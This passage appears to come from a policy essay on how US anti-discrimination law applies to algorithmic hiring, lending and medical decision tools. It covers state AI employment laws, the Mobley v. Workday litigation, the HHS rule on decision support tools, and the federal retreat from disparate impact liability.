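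Illinois House Bill 3773, which amended the state's Human Rights Act and took effect in January 2026, requires employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions. It forbids them to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal or the terms of employment, or to use ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. If the law banned only ZIP codes, a program could learn much the same from an applicant's high school, just as other signals were replaced after they were banned. The rule on effects also covers the use of high schools if it results in discrimination.

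Since October 2025, regulations from California's Civil Rights Council under the state's employment discrimination law have covered any computational process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates" a human one. That definition would cover all the New York banks, whatever weights they used. Employers must keep these systems' data for four years, and a court may consider whether an employer tested for bias and what it did about the results. Kleinberg and his co-authors argued that software is easier to question than a recruiter only if the law makes companies keep the evidence, which this rule partly does.

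These regulations require no audit, so using software costs an employer little. The employer can be sued if the software discriminates, but it can also be sued if its recruiters do. The remaining incentive to switch from software to recruiters is that recruiters leave less evidence of discrimination.

Texas adopted a much weaker rule. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in force since January 2026, forbids developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that disparate impact alone does not prove intent. The law therefore permits the most common kind of substitution, which is unintentional. When the car insurer in the earlier example dropped sex and refitted its model, the surcharge for plasterers tripled, though nobody intended it. A Texas employer whose hiring model behaved the same way would not break this law unless it had chosen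 the proxy on purpose, and it would be at risk only if it left proof.

### Mobley v. Workday

A federal court in California is hearing the main test of how old discrimination law applies to new software. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its platform, and none had hired him. Other applicants later joined the suit.

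A narrow reading of the law would have ended the case against Workday because it is not the employer. Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be its customers' "agent". According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. If that reasoning holds, an employer and its vendor can't each avoid liability by blaming the other. SCHUFA tried this in Europe and failed for a similar reason.

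The case relies largely on disparate impact, and *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* sets out the steps for proving it. Suppose an employer responds to a ban-the-box law by requiring a diploma, which 90 percent of its white applicants and 70 percent of its Black applicants have. Black applicants then meet the requirement at 0.78 times the white rate, and a Black applicant could use that ratio to challenge it. The employer would have to show that the diploma is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if it did, the applicant could win by showing that the employer had refused an alternative that served its needs as well, such as a skills test that 88 percent of white and 82 percent of Black applicants pass. The applicant would not have to prove why the employer chose the diploma.

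Three rulings in 2026 allowed most of the claims to proceed. In March, Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. HR Dive reports that she found the EEOC's longstanding interpretation persuasive. In July, she refused Workday's request for an immediate appeal because an appeal would not move the case forward, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

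The June 22 ruling is the most relevant to proxies. One plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that hiring tools can pick up signs of illness such as employment gaps, medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment, according to lawyers at Duane Morris. Lin allowed the claim to proceed under the federal disability law. Agan and Starr put year-long employment gaps on some of their fictitious applications as a possible hint of a criminal record. An employer that relied on gaps after losing the criminal-record box would penalize people who had been ill as well as people who had been in prison.

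Proving that claim will be difficult. The usual test for a proxy requires data on the hidden trait, but American employers generally may not ask about disabilities before making an offer, so neither Workday nor its customers are likely to have the data. The disability law also forbids selection criteria that screen out an individual with a disability and aren't necessary for the job, and a claim under that rule doesn't require statistics on a group.

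The June ruling also extended the reach of California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin let claims under the state's employment discrimination law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. An employer in a state with weak rules could therefore be using a tool that is subject to California's. Vendors could respond by moving their engineers, though that is a large step to take over one statute.

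None of this establishes that Workday's software discriminates. Workday calls the claims false and, according to The American Bazaar, denies that its tools make hiring decisions or look at protected traits. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing points out in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true. She summarized the March order as "not much, carry on". More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the tools treated anyone unfairly, which is a serious weakness in relying on lawsuits.

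### A health rule that covers flowcharts

The nearest thing to a technology-neutral rule on prediction tools is a 2024 rule from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) against discrimination by hospitals, clinics and insurers that receive federal money. It covers "patient care decision support tools", which include paper flowcharts for triage as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. Providers must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

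Kidney medicine shows why a rule should cover calculations done by hand as well as by computer. A standard equation from 2009 estimated kidney function from a blood test and multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. A result of 19 for a white patient became 22 for a Black patient with the same test, age and sex. Patients in the United States can start to build up waiting time for a transplant at 20 or below, so the Black patient had to get sicker before waiting time could start. Specialists replaced the equation in 2021. Doctors could calculate the result with software, a pocket calculator or a printed chart, so a rule that covered only algorithms running on a computer would have left the chart in use.

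The rule could be this broad because the duty it imposes is light. A hospital has to make reasonable efforts, but it doesn't have to hire an auditor for every flowchart. This provision doesn't cover a doctor who uses no tool, but the rule's general ban on discrimination still does.

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi vacated the parts of the rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS has announced that it will not enforce them (HHS, 2026; LeadingAge, *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*). The ruling was about the meaning of sex discrimination, so the duty to check decision tools appears to remain in force for race, national origin, age and disability. That duty's future is uncertain because the same administration has turned against other rules on unintended discrimination.

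### Regulating inputs or outcomes

An input restriction limits the information or tools a decision-maker may use, while an outcome rule controls the results, however they were produced. Most of the laws that caused displacement in hiring, insurance and lending restricted inputs.

The law professor Talia Gillis argues in *The Input Fallacy* (2022) that fair lending law relies too much on inspecting inputs. She simulated mortgage pricing by machine learning and found that disparities persisted whether the lender left out race, left out its obvious proxies, or used only approved inputs, because in a large data set almost anything correlates with race. She also found that including the protected trait can sometimes reduce disparities.

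If the car insurer drops sex and refits its model, men pay £27 more than women on average. If it averages sex out, as Pope and Sydnor propose, men pay £9 more. An inspector who checked only inputs would approve the refitted model and might reject the averaged one for using sex, even though the averaged model has the smaller price gap.

Gillis would have a regulator run each lender's pricing model on the same set of hypothetical borrowers. The regulator could then check whether similar borrowers pay similar prices and whether the model widens or narrows price gaps between groups compared with a baseline. A lender that served a poorer neighborhood would not look worse for that reason, because every lender would be tested on the same borrowers. The test requires a model that the regulator can run, so it works badly for a manager, who may decide differently when watched.

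Outcome rules also require someone to decide how large a gap is too large and which borrowers count as similar, and these are political choices. In hiring, small numbers are another problem. If a café picks three people at random from 20 white and 10 Black applicants, it will hire no Black applicants 28 percent of the time. An outcome rule can work for a chain or a vendor that processes thousands of applications, but the café's results would mostly reflect chance.

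In *Algorithmic Fairness and Economics* (2020), the economists Bo Cowgill and Catherine Tucker ask whether rules on algorithms push firms toward methods that are harder to inspect. The evidence from New York's hiring law doesn't settle the question.

*An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2020) models a regulator trying to stop firms that want to discriminate. In the model, the best rule requires firms to disclose their algorithms and the data behind them, but does not restrict how they train the algorithms. Under that rule, algorithms lead to less discrimination than if people made all the decisions, because prejudiced firms can no longer hide their reasons.

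The argument for disclosure assumes that firms will keep using algorithms once they have to disclose them. A prejudiced firm has the most to gain from returning decisions to its managers, whose reasons can't be inspected the way an algorithm can. Disclosure therefore works best alongside a rule on results that also covers managers' decisions. The United States has had such a rule in disparate impact law, but its government is now withdrawing from it.

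### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which calls disparate impact liability unconstitutional and tells agencies to revise their regulations to match. That September, the Associated Press reported that the EEOC would close pending complaints based on disparate impact alone. Workers can still sue their employers, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination law in 1991. Baker Donelson's *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind* notes that an executive order generally doesn't change the law and that the courts have the final word.

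In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalized a rule that ends its use of disparate impact to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports. The rule removes the "effects test" from Regulation B and took effect on July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* calls it a historic retreat from nearly 50 years of enforcement.

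Most home loans keep some protection because the Fair Housing Act covers them separately. The effect will be greatest for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some small-business credit, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). Outsiders already knew least about these loans, because consumer lenders outside the mortgage business generally may not ask applicants' race or sex.

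Suppose a state forbids car lenders to use ZIP codes, and one lender's model relies more on the make and age of the car instead. The lender doesn't mean to discriminate, but its refusal rate for Black applicants rises from 20 to 30 percent while the rate for white applicants stays at 15 percent. Under the old federal regulation, an examiner who estimated applicants' race from their names and addresses could have asked the lender to justify the new variables. Under the new one, the examiner needs evidence that the lender meant to discriminate.

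The administration objects that companies worried about racial disparities in their results will treat people differently by race to reduce them, which is itself discrimination. The worry has some basis, since an employer can avoid a lawsuit over its hiring ratio by quietly favoring some applicants. But disparate impact law never required equal results. A lender could keep an accurate criterion that its business needed unless a less discriminatory one worked as well. Firms catch bad substitutes by searching for that alternative, and a rule that bans only intentional discrimination gives them no reason to search.

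States can fill part of the gap. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey still have strict rules. Colorado's 2026 law leaves the state's existing discrimination law in place and adds that using automated technology is no defense. It also voids contract terms that shift a developer's or an employer's liability for its own discrimination onto the other. These provisions may matter more than the notices because they apply to the outcome of a decision.

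The federal position could change again, because a lawsuit in Washington, D.C., seeks to overturn the lending rule, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a guide for consumer lawyers. The Department of Housing and Urban Development has also proposed removing its own disparate impact regulation under the Fair Housing Act. Home buyers would then have to rely on the Supreme Court's 2015 decision that the statute itself allows such claims, and they would need the money to bring one.
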